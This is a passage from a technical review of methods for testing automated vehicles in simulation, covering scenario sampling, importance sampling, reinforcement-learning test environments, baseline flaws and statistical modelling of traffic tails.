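In *SOTIF-Compliant Scenario Generation Using Semi-Concrete Scenarios and Parameter Sampling*, Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) took Klück and colleagues' results as a reason to start from combinatorial testing. But they saw a weakness in how it handles continuous parameters. An expert has to replace a range of speeds, for example, with a few fixed values, and a speed that is representative for a straight road may be a poor choice for a sharp bend.

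Their alternative, a "semi-concrete" scenario, fixes categories such as vehicle type but leaves continuous parameters as ranges, from which the tester draws random values. Each range can be the parameter's full range or one of three sub-ranges, which the array combines systematically.

The researchers compared both versions against fixed values chosen by experts, using an adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the car ahead. They created 50 faulty versions of the controller so that they knew which faults existed, then counted how many of these versions each set of tests detected. They drew the random values ten times.

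| Coverage | Source of values | Scenarios | Faults detected, compared with expert values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | Full ranges | 5 | More (*p* = 0.042) |
| Single values | Sub-ranges | 7 | Possibly more (*p* < 0.069) |
| Pairs of values | Full ranges | 30 | About the same (*p* = 1.0) |
| Pairs of values | Sub-ranges | 80 | More (*p* < 0.005) |

The two sets built from expert-chosen values had 7 and 80 scenarios. Sampling from the full parameter ranges matched the results of the 80-scenario set with only 30 scenarios, while sampling from sub-ranges found more faults with the same testing effort.

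Birkemeyer, Fuchs and colleagues then added feedback. If no object came into the sensor's view within the first 10 seconds, they drew new values, up to 50 times. This clearly helped only the set of five scenarios (*p* = 0.03), where one empty scenario wastes a fifth of the set, compared with just over 1% of a set of 80. The feedback required a median of 1.2% more simulation for full ranges and 14% more for sub-ranges.

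This feedback removes irrelevant tests but does not steer toward near misses, so the experiment provides little evidence about exploitation. The experiment also had no purely random baseline, and the injected faults may be easier to find than real ones. Test sets that detected fewer than half of the faulty versions were outliers.

### A comparison with a known answer

To measure the error in an estimate, researchers have to know the true value. Yang, Imberg and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of adaptive sampling methods in scenario generation*, obtained it by running every scenario in their study. They started from 44 real rear-end crashes in Sweden and replaced the braking of the driver behind with a model. They varied how long that driver kept looking away from the road after the danger became visible, with 67 values from 0 to 6.6 s, and how hard the driver could brake, with 15 values.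 Each combination ran with and without a prototype emergency brake:

44 · 67 · 15 · 2 = 88,440 simulations.

Everyday driving data gave the probability of each glance, and recorded rear-end crashes gave the probability of each braking level. With these weights, the emergency brake prevented 84.5% of the crashes.

Yang and colleagues then used each sampling method to estimate that percentage and the average reductions in impact speed and injury risk from a fraction of the simulations. They repeated every method 200 times and calculated the root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared difference from the true value. This measure reveals when a method is consistently wrong, which an error calculated from a single campaign's own results does not. In the earlier example of a missed failure region, the root mean squared error over 200 campaigns would be about 15.9 in 100,000,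 five times the estimate.

Yang and colleagues compared two importance samplers with fixed distributions and an adaptive method called active sampling. One fixed sampler favoured common combinations of glance and braking. The other, severity sampling, also took account of glance length, braking level and the highest impact speed possible in each crash. Active sampling fits a machine-learning model after each batch and chooses scenario *i* with a probability proportional to

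*wᵢ*·√(*pᵢ*[(*yᵢ* − *m*)² + *s*²]).

Here *wᵢ* is the scenario's real-world probability, *pᵢ* the predicted chance of a crash without the emergency brake, *yᵢ* the predicted benefit of the brake, *m* the estimated average benefit and *s* the model's typical error. If *m* is 23 km/h and *s* is 5 km/h, a scenario with a predicted benefit of 60 km/h is about seven times as likely to be drawn as an equally common one with the same crash risk and a predicted benefit of 25 km/h, because it could shift the average more.

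Active sampling had the lowest error for all three quantities, except in small samples, where the methods performed alike. Its lead over severity sampling disappeared when both methods used either stratification or rules for inferring results without simulation.

Stratification here means sampling each of the 44 original crashes separately. Their chance of a crash without the emergency brake ranged from 0.04% to 100%, so unstratified sampling could leave some with hardly any useful results. Dividing the tests equally was a natural choice because each original crash counted equally toward the final average. It can work much less well in ordinary traffic, where scenarios differ in frequency, as in the earlier comparison of logical scenarios.

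### Inferring results without running them

The inference rules rely on monotonicity. In the simulations without the emergency brake, a longer glance or weaker braking never makes the outcome better. Yang and colleagues drew four conclusions from this:

1. If a scenario ends safely without the emergency brake, so do all those with shorter glances and stronger braking.
2. If a scenario is safe without the emergency brake, it is also safe with it.
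3. If the emergency brake prevents a crash, it also prevents the milder versions.
4. If the driver hits the car ahead at the highest possible speed, before braking at all, longer glances and weaker braking give the same impact speed.

One simulation can therefore determine the results of many others. Suppose a simulation of one of the 44 crashes ends safely without the emergency brake, with a glance of 2.0 s and the sixth-weakest braking level. There are 21 glance values up to 2.0 s and 10 braking levels at least that strong, so 210 combinations are safe for that crash. They are also safe with the emergency brake, so one run gives 420 results.

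At 6,000 simulations, about 7% of the full set, these rules cut active sampling's error by 32% to 89%, depending on the quantity estimated. If error falls with the square root of the number of simulations, a 32% cut without the rules would take about twice as many simulations, and an 89% cut would take about 80 times as many, more than the full set contains.

With two parameters, monotonicity makes sampling almost unnecessary. A tester can start with the longest glance and strongest braking. If that scenario crashes, every weaker braking level at that glance also crashes, so the tester moves to the next shorter glance. If it is safe, every shorter glance at that braking level is also safe, so the tester moves to the next weaker level. This finds the whole boundary between safe and crashing scenarios in at most 67 + 15 − 1 = 81 simulations, compared with 1,005 for the full grid. The reduction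 shrinks quickly as parameters are added. With seven parameters of ten values each, the boundary can contain about half a million scenarios.

The second and third rules also only work if the emergency brake behaves consistently. Suppose it never activated when the driver was already braking. After a short glance, the driver might brake too weakly and crash, while after a long glance the emergency brake would apply full force and stop the car in time. The safe result for the long glance would then cause the rules to miss the crash for the short one.

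Automated vehicles can violate monotonicity in similar ways. Li and colleagues checked whether autopilots that had passed a difficult test also passed easier ones at the same kind of junction or lane change. Among the four modular autopilots, which divide driving among separate components, Apollo failed easier tests during lane changes in 3.9% of cases, and the other three showed no such failures. All four end-to-end autopilots, which use machine learning for the whole task, failed easier tests in one or two types of scenario, in 1.7% to 7.3% of cases.

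Testers also can't always assume that a run starting in one state covers the later states it passes through. When Apollo braked from 30 m/s, it passed through 27.5 m/s on the way to a stop. When it started at 27.5 m/s, it needed 26 m more to stop than it had needed after slowing to that speed in the first run.

Testers can check the rules by running a random sample of the scenarios they would otherwise skip. If 1.7% of the inferred results were wrong, 300 checks would have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one error. The checks could still miss much rarer errors, which may be the ones that matter for corner cases.

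Yang and colleagues caution that their methods may be less effective for finding corner cases than for estimating averages, and suggest Bayesian optimisation or anomaly detection instead. Without the emergency brake, 38.5% of their simulations ended in a crash, so the experiment did not test how the methods perform when failures are very rare.

### Parallel batches

Adaptive methods update only between batches, so simulations cannot benefit from the results of others in the same batch. Yang and colleagues tested active sampling with batches of 44, 132 and 440 simulations, using both stratification and the inference rules. For the same total number of simulations, increasing the batch size from 44 to 132 raised the error only slightly, while increasing it to 440 raised the error more noticeably.

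Larger batches can still save time. Suppose a computing cluster can run up to 440 simulations at once and each round takes a minute. With batches of 44, 6,000 simulations take 137 minutes. If batches of 440 required 20% more simulations for the same accuracy, they would take 17 minutes. The smaller batch is better for a tester who pays per simulation, and the larger one is better for a tester with idle computers and a deadline.

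### Weak baselines

A flaw in the random baseline can make a method look much better than random testing. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024) repeats an experiment by Haq and others in which MORLOT, a reinforcement-learning tester, clearly beat random testing. The replication used three routes and 20 four-hour runs of each method.

The random baseline had a setting that switched on collision sensors. When a sensor registered a collision, the recorded distance usually stopped just short of the threshold for a violation, so the crash did not count. MORLOT's code corrected for this, but the baseline's did not. The replication team ran the random baseline with the setting on and off:

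| Route | Violations with MORLOT | Random, sensors on | Random, sensors off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 1.70 | 6.20 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 5.50 | 15.35 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 1.10 | 5.30 |

MORLOT no longer had its three- to fivefold lead. The team found that MORLOT could hardly learn because it stored every exact combination of 19 continuous values as a separate situation, and the same combination rarely occurred twice.

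A version with a neural network, which can recognise similar situations, did better. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight and right-turn routes, but fewer on the left-turn route. There it learned to bring the other car closer to the tested vehicle, which improved its score on the objective without causing more crashes.

Other baselines are weak by design, such as the full grid that Awasthi and colleagues used. Developers have little incentive to strengthen a baseline, and a comparison in which their method loses may never be published. Published gains are therefore probably too high on average, though it is hard to say by how much.

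Recent comparisons with random testing give mixed results. *Dynasto* used a genetic algorithm and random search to choose the starting conditions of tests, and the two found statistically similar numbers of failure patterns. *SafePlanner* (2026) tested the part of a driving system that plans its path, and found 10 bugs with its full method and 4 with random inputs. Random testing found all of its bugs in the first three hours, while the full method kept finding new ones throughout the seven-hour experiment, so the size of a method's advantage can depend on how long the tests run.

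Setup time can also change which method is faster. *SimFusion* (2026) combines simulators of different accuracy and uses a trained predictor to reduce the number of computationally intensive runs. It took 44 s per confirmed failure, or 62 s including the time to prepare the predictor. A surrogate-assisted search took 99 s, including training. However, the 62 s figure spreads the preparation over six test campaigns. If the predictor were used for only one campaign, and that campaign found as many failures as the average one, *SimFusion* would take about 152 s per failure and the surrogate-assisted search would be faster.

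## Experiments that estimate crash rates in simulated traffic and on test tracks

To estimate a crash rate, testers need a model of how often each situation occurs in traffic and a way to produce dangerous situations. Since 2016, researchers have published methods that cut the testing needed by a factor of between 2 and more than 100,000 compared with ordinary sampling. These figures are hard to compare because some are based on miles and others on the number of tests. They all concern the crash rate in modelled traffic, which may differ from the rate on real roads.

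### Accelerated evaluation of lane changes

Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, applied importance sampling to cut-ins. They started from 403,581 lane changes that instrumented cars had recorded around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing. They described each one by the other car's speed, the reciprocal of the gap and the reciprocal of the time to collision. Using reciprocals puts the dangerous cases in the upper tail, since a gap of 50 m becomes 0.02 and one of 5 m becomes 0.2.

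The researchers tested a simulated car with adaptive cruise control and an emergency brake modelled on that of a 2011 Volvo. They counted a "conflict" when this car came alongside the other car or within about 9 m of its rear bumper. They used the cross-entropy method to find sampling distributions for conflicts and for crashes, and reused the crash distributions to estimate injuries.

| Event | Miles of ordinary driving | Miles of accelerated driving | Ratio |
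|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 45,300 | 16.4 | 2,770 |
| Crash | 47.1 million | 4,020 | 11,700 |
| Moderate to fatal injury | 47.0 million | 2,530 | 18,600 |

For conflicts, most of the reduction in driving distance comes from leaving out uneventful driving. The recorded cars covered 7.64 miles per closing lane change, while each simulation covered only the lane change itself, about 70 m. Plain sampling took 5,900 simulated lane changes to estimate the conflict rate, and importance sampling took 364, a reduction by a factor of 16. Simulating only the lane changes accounts for the remaining factor of about 170, with or without importance sampling.

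Zhao and colleagues fitted a heavy-tailed distribution to the reciprocal gap but sampled from an exponential one, which has a thinner tail. A very short gap can therefore get an enormous weight, and an estimate can look precise before any such gap has been sampled. For conflicts, at least, the accelerated estimate converged to the estimate from plain sampling.

### A complete driving system on a motorway

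O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, tested a whole driving system, including a neural network that steers from camera images. The simulated vehicle shared 2 km of a Californian motorway with five other cars, driven by a second network trained on recorded traffic. The parameters were the cars' starting positions, directions and speeds, plus 404 numbers inside the second network that affect how it drives.

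The cross-entropy method learned to box in the tested vehicle and speed up the cars behind it by 20%. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous events as plain sampling. The paper reports a speed-up of 10 to 300·*P* over real-world testing, where *P* is the number of processors. Running simulations in parallel and faster than real time accounts for a factor of up to 30·*P*.

A "dangerous event" here was a time to collision below a threshold, whether or not the cars touched. For the camera-based system, both methods had 50,000 runs. The table gives the estimated probability per 100,000 runs, with standard errors:

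| Threshold | Cross-entropy | Plain sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.22 s | 5.9 ± 1.8 | 11.3 ± 4.6 |
| 0.23 s | 13.0 ± 2.9 | 20.6 ± 6.2 |
| 0.24 s | 19.0 ± 3.1 | 43.2 ± 9.0 |
| 0.25 s | 45.2 ± 13.5 | 67.5 ± 11.3 |

The cross-entropy estimate is lower in every row, and at 0.24 s the difference is about 2.5 standard errors. The rows are not independent, so chance could explain the pattern, but so could a failure region that the sampler missed. O'Kelly and colleagues also limited how far the sampler could change the other cars' driving, to keep the weight calculation stable. This limit may have prevented the sampler from generating some dangerous behaviour.

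### Why continuous traffic is harder

A cut-in has two or three parameters, but continuous traffic has far more because every nearby driver keeps making new choices. A 25 km motorway trip at 30 m/s takes about 14 minutes. If eight neighbouring cars each choose a manoeuvre every 0.1 s, the trip contains about 67,000 choices, each a dimension of the scenario.

Importance sampling copes badly with so many dimensions. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, cite a lower limit on the variance of a single run, relative to the squared failure probability:

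*e^D* − 1,

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the ideal sampling distribution and the one in use. If the choices are independent, their contributions to *D* add up. Suppose the tester changes the distribution of every choice and misses the ideal by only 0.01 each time. The limit is then 1.7 for 100 choices and about 22,000 for 1,000 choices. For a relative error of 10%, the tester would need at least 170 runs in the first case and 2.2 million in the second.

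This is a version of the "curse of dimensionality", the exponential growth of a space with the number of its variables. *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2024) describes a second obstacle, which is that nearly every simulated drive ends without a crash and so gives a program almost no information about crashes. Programs have learned to play Go well despite its astronomical number of positions, but they can learn from every game because every game has a winner.

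Liu and Feng define the rarity *r* of critical data as −log₁₀ of its probability, so *r* is 6 if one sample in a million is critical. A neural network learns by estimating, from a batch of samples, how to adjust its parameters. Liu and Feng prove that the variance of this estimate is at least 10^*r* times as high when it uses every sample in the batch as when it uses only the critical ones. At *r* = 6, the uncritical samples add so much noise that the useful signal is hard to detect.

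The proof assumes that uncritical samples cancel out on average but that each one is as influential as a critical sample. Liu and Feng consider this roughly true early in training, when the network's parameters are still random. The problem also grows as vehicles improve, because safer vehicles produce fewer crashes to learn from.

They argue that the shape of the tail is not essential to this problem. This is compatible with the earlier theory about light and heavy tails, because the shape affects which combinations of values lead to failure, while rarity determines how much data a program needs before any failures appear.

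### Natural traffic with a few hostile moves

Feng and colleagues' 2021 method changes only some manoeuvres. A few may be enough, because crashes involving only one or two vehicles accounted for about 91.5% of fatal injuries in US motor vehicle crashes in 2018. The rest can follow ordinary traffic, as in plain sampling, whose error does not depend on the number of dimensions. Feng and colleagues call the result a "naturalistic and adversarial driving environment".

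In their motorway simulation, each car has 33 possible manoeuvres per second: 31 levels of acceleration or braking and a lane change to either side. Each second, the program goes through these steps:

1. It looks up how often recorded drivers chose each manoeuvre in the same situation.
2. It estimates how likely each manoeuvre is to cause a crash with the tested vehicle. The tested vehicle's software is unknown, so a stand-in built from simple car-following and lane-change formulas takes its place.
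3. It multiplies the two numbers to get the manoeuvre's "criticality", and adds up the criticalities for each car.
4. It selects the car with the highest total. If every total is zero, all cars drive naturally.
5. With probability *ε*, the selected car draws its manoeuvre from ordinary traffic. Otherwise it draws in proportion to criticality.

Suppose a driver in the next lane would cut in with probability 0.001, and the stand-in would crash in a fifth of those cases. If no other manoeuvre is dangerous, the criticality is 0.0002 and comes entirely from the cut-in. With *ε* = 0.5, the driver cuts in with probability 0.5·0.001 + 0.5 = 0.5005, about 500 times as often as in traffic.

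To correct for this, the program gives each run a weight. At every altered moment, it multiplies the weight by the manoeuvre's real probability divided by the probability it used:

| What the driver does | Real probability | Probability in the test | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts in | 0.001 | 0.5005 | 0.002 |
| Stays in lane | 0.999 | 0.4995 | 2 |

A crash after one such cut-in counts as 0.002 of a crash. If the driver stays in lane at one critical moment, then cuts in at the next and causes a crash, that crash counts as 0.004. Unaltered moments have a factor of 1. The average over all runs, counting safe runs as zero, is an unbiased estimate of the crash rate in the simulated traffic.

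Feng and colleagues tested two simulated vehicles on 400 m stretches of motorway, until the half-width of a 90% confidence interval was 30% of the estimate:

| Vehicle | Miles per crash | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests with hostile moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 513,000 | 43.9 million | 87,400 |
| Trained by reinforcement learning | 1.54 million | 141 million | 23,200 |

The program reduced the number of tests needed about 500-fold and 6,000-fold, although it altered less than 2% of nearby cars' manoeuvres. The 6,000-fold figure is quite uncertain. In a separate experiment with ten repetitions for each of three values of *ε*, the learned vehicle needed between 2,270 and 9,400 tests on average, far fewer than the 23,200 in the table.

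The weights also limit how long a test can be, because in a long test a few runs with very large weights could dominate the estimate. With *ε* = 0.5, each critical moment can double a run's weight. The rule-based vehicle met about 6.5 such moments per mile, or 1.6 in a 400 m test. In a 25 km trip it would meet about 100, so the largest possible weight would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

### Training on the critical moments only

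A 2023 successor, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* by Feng, Sun and colleagues, replaces the fixed *ε* with a neural network that sets the probability of a hostile move by the selected car at each critical moment. If this probability is 0.01 in the example above, each critical moment in which the car stays in lane multiplies the weight by only 1.009, and 100 such moments multiply it by about 2.5.

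Ordinary reinforcement learning could not train such a network, because crashes were too rare. The "dense" version changes the training data:

1. It simulates many drives and marks a moment as critical if a crash could follow within about a second.
2. It deletes all other moments and joins the critical ones into a shorter chain. A drive without any critical moments drops out completely.
3. It passes the final reward back along this chain, so the result of a crash quickly reaches the manoeuvres that led to it.

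Feng and colleagues first tested dense learning on a simpler task, in which a network controlled the eight cars nearest the tested vehicle and received a reward for each crash. Dense learning discarded 80.5% of the drives and 99.3% of the time steps, and the network learned to cause crashes. An otherwise identical network trained on all the data made no progress. In one of the learned crashes, a car cut in and made the tested vehicle brake, which let a car behind it change lanes 2.8 s later and cause a collision. Ordinary learning would have had to connect the two manoeuvres across 28 non-critical time steps.

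Estimating a crash rate requires a different reward, since a sampler that causes as many crashes as possible can give a poor estimate. A drive without a crash scores zero. A drive with a crash scores

−*W*₁·*W*₂,

where *W*₁ is the drive's weight under the network in training and *W*₂ its weight under the rule that generated the data. Maximising this reward minimises the variance of the estimated crash rate.

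The rule that generates the training data has to differ from the rule the network learns. When the network generated its own training data, it could raise its score by avoiding crashes with large weights, and the resulting test environment underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore used a fixed rule to generate the data, under which the selected car made a hostile move with probability 0.01 at each critical moment.

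On a simulated three-lane motorway, the method kept most of its advantage over longer trips:

| Length of each test | Tests in ordinary traffic | Tests in the learned environment | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 100 million | 44,000 | 2,300 |
| 2 km | 25 million | 17,000 | 1,500 |
| 4 km | 9.4 million | 4,500 | 2,100 |
| 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |

These counts exclude the training simulations, which ran on 500 processor cores. A tester can train the environment once and use it for several vehicles. Without further training, it gave an accurate estimate for a second simulated vehicle with about 1,000 times fewer tests than testing in ordinary traffic required.

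The researchers also checked the estimates against 234 million ordinary runs on a two-lane motorway. The weighted crash rates agreed with those from the ordinary runs, both in total and by type of crash. However, at a crash rate of 1.58 in 10 million, the ordinary runs contained only about 37 crashes. Their total crash rate therefore has a standard error of about 16%, and a type of crash that makes up a few per cent of the total might not appear at all.

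### A real car in virtual traffic

Feng and colleagues then tested a real Lincoln saloon running Autoware, an open-source driving system. It drove on a 4 km motorway loop and on the streets of Mcity, a test site at the University of Michigan. The other cars existed only in a simulation that ran in step with the real vehicle. The estimates reached the same 30% precision after 156 tests on the motorway, where ordinary sampling would have needed about 25 million, and after 117 in Mcity, where it would have needed about 21 million.

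According to Warner and colleagues, earlier demonstrations of learning-based importance sampling were limited to simple planners. These tests go further because Autoware is a full driving system. But the simulation sent the virtual cars' positions to the vehicle by radio, so the vehicle's sensors did not have to detect them. The virtual drivers also followed a simplified traffic model, because the full model would still have required about 10,000 laps. The savings of more than 100,000-fold apply to this simplified traffic.

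Nobody could drive 25 million laps to check the result, so a type of crash that the learned environment rarely produced could have gone unnoticed.

### What the estimated rates assume

In these papers, "unbiased" means that a method gives the same average result as plain sampling in the same simulated traffic, so any error in the traffic model carries over into the estimate.

The 2021 traffic model is based on motorway driving recorded in daylight on dry roads. It assumes that drivers choose their manoeuvres independently of one another, based only on current positions and speeds. Cars finish every lane change within a second and never brake harder than 4 m/s², so no car ahead makes a real emergency stop. A manoeuvre that no recorded driver made in a given situation has probability zero, so it never occurs in the tests. The model therefore leaves out part of the tail that the tests should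 explore.

A poor stand-in vehicle leaves the estimate unbiased, because the selected car still sometimes follows ordinary traffic, but it can make the estimate far too low in any campaign of realistic size. Suppose the tested vehicle has two weaknesses, each of which causes one crash in 10 million ordinary tests. The stand-in shares the first, a tendency to crash in fast cut-ins, but not the second, late sensors that cause crashes in slow cut-ins at very short range. The program then makes fast cut-ins more common and leaves slow ones at their natural frequency. In 90,000 tests, the chance of seeing even one crash from the late sensors is about 0.9%, so the tester would almost always report half the true crash rate.

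Feng and colleagues suggest building the stand-in from test results for earlier versions of the vehicle. This should help with defects that persist between versions, though not with new ones.

### High-dimensional noise and small test budgets

Four members of O'Kelly's team later developed neural bridge sampling, another method for estimating the probability of rare failures. Feng and colleagues' 2023 paper lists it among methods that mainly suit short scenarios with few other road users. Each road user adds dimensions to the problem, and camera images also add a great many.

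In *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties*, Arief, Cen and colleagues (2022) estimated how often a traffic-sign classifier misreads a sign. Their method, Deep Importance Sampling, resembles Deep-PrAE, the upper-bound method described earlier. A neural network predicts the failure region, and the tester samples around that region's dominating points.

Unlike Deep-PrAE, it uses the network's best guess at the region instead of a deliberately enlarged one, and runs the real classifier on each sample. The estimate is closer to the true rate but comes without a guarantee that it is not too low. Arief and colleagues report that the method needed 43 times fewer samples than plain sampling to reach a relative error of 10%, and over 600 times fewer in the traffic-sign experiment when misreadings were very rare. The method assumes normally distributed inputs, and the network can learn only from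 failures in the first batch of tests.

Physical tests take so much time that a tester may be able to run only a few dozen, and few-shot testing is designed for such small numbers. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a paper on dense reinforcement learning, cites a few-shot method that chooses scenarios by how well they cover their neighbourhoods and how similar they are.

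*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a driving test that assumes a vehicle that passes one scenario will very probably pass similar ones in its neighbourhood. It also assumes that neighbourhoods are smaller for harder scenarios. Hard cut-ins therefore get more tests than easy ones, while trivial cut-ins and those where a crash is unavoidable get none. If the vehicle passes every test, the method certifies the skill at a chosen confidence level, such as 95%.

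That level does not weight situations by how often they occur in traffic, so it is not a crash rate. The assumption also fails for the merging vehicle described earlier, which passes the test at two distances but crashes at distances between them.

### Autoware's crash rate in 2026

Liu and colleagues combine this driving test with an estimate of the crash rate in simulated traffic that includes hostile moves. Recorded driving contains too few mistakes to reproduce real crash rates, so they added human error to the traffic model. Each simulated driver sometimes overlooks a neighbouring car for a while. Liu and colleagues then adjusted how often each type of error occurred until the mix of crashes resembled police statistics.

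In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the simulated human drivers crash 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the Michigan records. These rates are close partly because of the adjustment, which does not determine how often drivers make mistakes that others compensate for. If drivers made twice as many mistakes and each was half as likely to lead to a crash, the human crash rate would be the same, but the rate would change for an automated vehicle that responds differently from a human.

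The researchers ran a recent version of Autoware for about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity, again without testing its perception. It crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as human drivers. At that rate, ordinary sampling would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 simulated miles. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the method works for a vehicle that rarely crashes.

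Autoware passed 6 of the 14 skills in the driving test. It crashed in 71% of runs in which an oncoming car strayed into its lane, and in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk. It had no crashes in 36 different cut-ins, each run three times, and a tester who examined only cut-ins would have thought it safe. The test favours difficult cases, so these rates don't apply to ordinary traffic.

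The laps also exposed faults that did not require extreme behaviour from other drivers. At one junction, Autoware stopped during a left turn on green because it predicted that a car on the cross street would run a red light. Its prediction software did not account for traffic lights, so an ordinary car approaching a red light was enough to cause the error. In a small roundabout, Autoware got stuck while replanning its path around a car that had edged in slightly. This happened only at particular relative positions of the two cars. The developers fixed the fault after Liu and colleagues reported it.

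On the real Mcity track, the Lincoln with Autoware also crashed into virtual cars several times, but the researchers did not drive enough laps to estimate a crash rate. They also tested a Tesla Model 3 running Full Self-Driving 12.5.5 against robot-mounted dummies of a left-turning car and a child crossing the road. The car passed all ten tests. Even if the tests had been sampled randomly from traffic, ten passes would show only that the failure probability was at most 26%, at 95% confidence.

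## Recorded traffic: how the tails are measured

Researchers fit a traffic model's distributions to recordings of real driving. Testers most need the fit to be accurate in the tails, but it is least certain there because the recordings contain very few extreme values.

### Instrumented cars, drones and crash files

In a naturalistic driving study, such as the one behind the Ann Arbor lane changes, researchers put sensors in cars and record everyday trips. Smaller projects may use a single vehicle, as Karunakaran and colleagues did with a Volkswagen estate whose laser scanners located lane markings and tracked nearby cars. For each lane change, they kept the data from 8 seconds before the other car crossed the marking to 4 seconds after. They collected 81 cut-ins and 53 cut-outs (in which a car ahead leaves the lane).

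A drone can film every vehicle on a stretch of road at once. The best-known drone dataset, highD, contains more than 16 hours of traffic from six locations on German motorways, including about 100,000 vehicles. Each vehicle stays in view for only about 420 m, so the total distance recorded is roughly 26,000 miles. At the Michigan rate of three crashes per million miles, a recording of that size would contain 0.08 crashes on average.

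Crash databases hold police reports, operators' reports and reconstructions, such as those of the 44 rear-end crashes that Yang and colleagues used. They contain extreme situations but leave out the far more numerous similar situations that ended safely.

Measurement errors widen all of these distributions. If the true values are normal with a standard deviation of 1 and the tracking errors have a standard deviation of 0.3, measured values exceed 4 about twice as often as true values do.

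### Fitting a curve to the data

An analyst usually picks a family of distributions, such as the normal, and fits it by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the recorded values most probable. Every recorded value counts equally, so a handful of extreme cut-ins among thousands of ordinary ones barely affects the fit.

Kernel density estimation places a small bell curve over each recorded value and adds up the curves, so the analyst doesn't have to choose a family of distributions. It works well where values are dense, but beyond the most extreme recorded value, the estimate is just the edges of the last few bell curves, whose width the analyst chose.

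Even a large dataset contains few events far into the tail. Of the 173,692 Ann Arbor lane changes with a closing gap, about 1,737 lie beyond the level that one in 100 exceeds, enough to estimate that share with a relative error of 2.4%. About 17 lie beyond the one-in-10,000 level, where the relative error is 24%. The expected number beyond the one-in-a-million level is 0.17.

An analyst who estimates a standard deviation from 81 cut-ins is typically off by 8%, even after correctly assuming a normal distribution. If the true value is 8% higher than the estimate, a threshold that seems to be 4 standard deviations from the mean is only 3.7 away, and traffic crosses it more than three times as often as the analyst believes.

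### The same variance with a different tail

Choosing the wrong family can do much more damage. The table compares a normal distribution with a Student *t* distribution with 4 degrees of freedom, a heavy-tailed curve scaled here to have the same variance. It gives the number of values above each threshold per 100,000:

| Threshold, in standard deviations | Normal | Student *t* | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
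| 1 | 15,900 | 11,500 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 2,280 | 2,370 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 135 | 662 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 240 | 76 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 106 | 3,700 |

The curves agree almost exactly at 2 standard deviations. An analyst with 1,000 recorded cut-ins would expect 23 values above that threshold under the normal distribution and 24 under the Student *t*. But if the vehicle fails above 4 standard deviations, its failure rate is 76 times as high under the Student *t* as under the normal distribution.

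A small sample may not show the difference between the two curves above 4 standard deviations. Even if the Student *t* is correct, there is an 82% chance that none of 81 cut-ins lies in that range. Importance sampling would give a precise estimate under either curve, but one of the two estimates would be wrong by a factor of 76.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Piecewise models fit the middle and the tail separately, so ordinary values no longer determine the tail's shape. Below a threshold *u*, the analyst uses the recorded values or a smooth curve through them, and above it fits a different curve to only the excesses, the amounts by which values exceed *u*.

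Extreme value theory supplies that curve. For most common continuous distributions, the excesses over a sufficiently high threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

P(*X* > *x*) ≈ P(*X* > *u*)·(1 + *ξ*(*x* − *u*)/*σ*)^(−1/*ξ*).

Here *σ* sets the scale and *ξ* the shape. When *ξ* is positive, the tail is heavy; a Student *t* distribution with 4 degrees of freedom has *ξ* = 0.25. When *ξ* is zero, the second factor becomes the exponential curve *e*^(−(*x* − *u*)/*σ*), which is the limiting case for the normal distribution. When *ξ* is negative, the tail stops at a finite maximum.

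Suppose an analyst has 10,000 recorded cut-ins and uses the reciprocal of the time to collision, so that larger values are more dangerous. In 100 of the cut-ins, the time to collision falls below 2 s, which puts the reciprocal above 0.5 per second. The fitted scale is 0.1 per second. The analyst wants to know how often the time to collision falls below 1 s:

| Shape *ξ* | Cut-ins below 1 s, per 100,000 |
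|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 1 |
| 0 | 7 |
| 0.1 | 17 |
| 0.2 | 31 |

With 100 excesses, the standard error of *ξ* is about 0.1. An estimate of zero is therefore compatible with every row, from an impossible event to one that occurs 31 times in 100,000 cut-ins. Lowering the threshold to 3 s would give more data, but the generalised Pareto curve may not fit those milder cases.

The extrapolation also assumes that crashes arise in the same way as near misses. Suppose a risk parameter has a standard normal distribution among attentive drivers, but one driver in 1,000 is looking at a phone, and the spread among those drivers is three times as large. They raise the share of values above 2 by just 1%, but nearly quadruple the share above 4, from 3.2 to 12.3 in 100,000. A tail fitted to the values above 2 would therefore be based almost entirely on attentive drivers.

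### What independence leaves out

A perfect fit for each parameter would still say little about joint tails. Consider two normally distributed parameters, each beyond the level that it exceeds one time in 100:

| Correlation | How often both are beyond that level |
|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 in 7 million |
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 in 780 |

Sampling parameters independently can make combinations of extreme values too common or too rare. If drivers who approach fast tend to leave longer gaps when they cut in, independent sampling will produce far too many fast cut-ins at short range. Rain makes roads slippery and reduces visibility, so independent sampling will produce too few drives with both problems.

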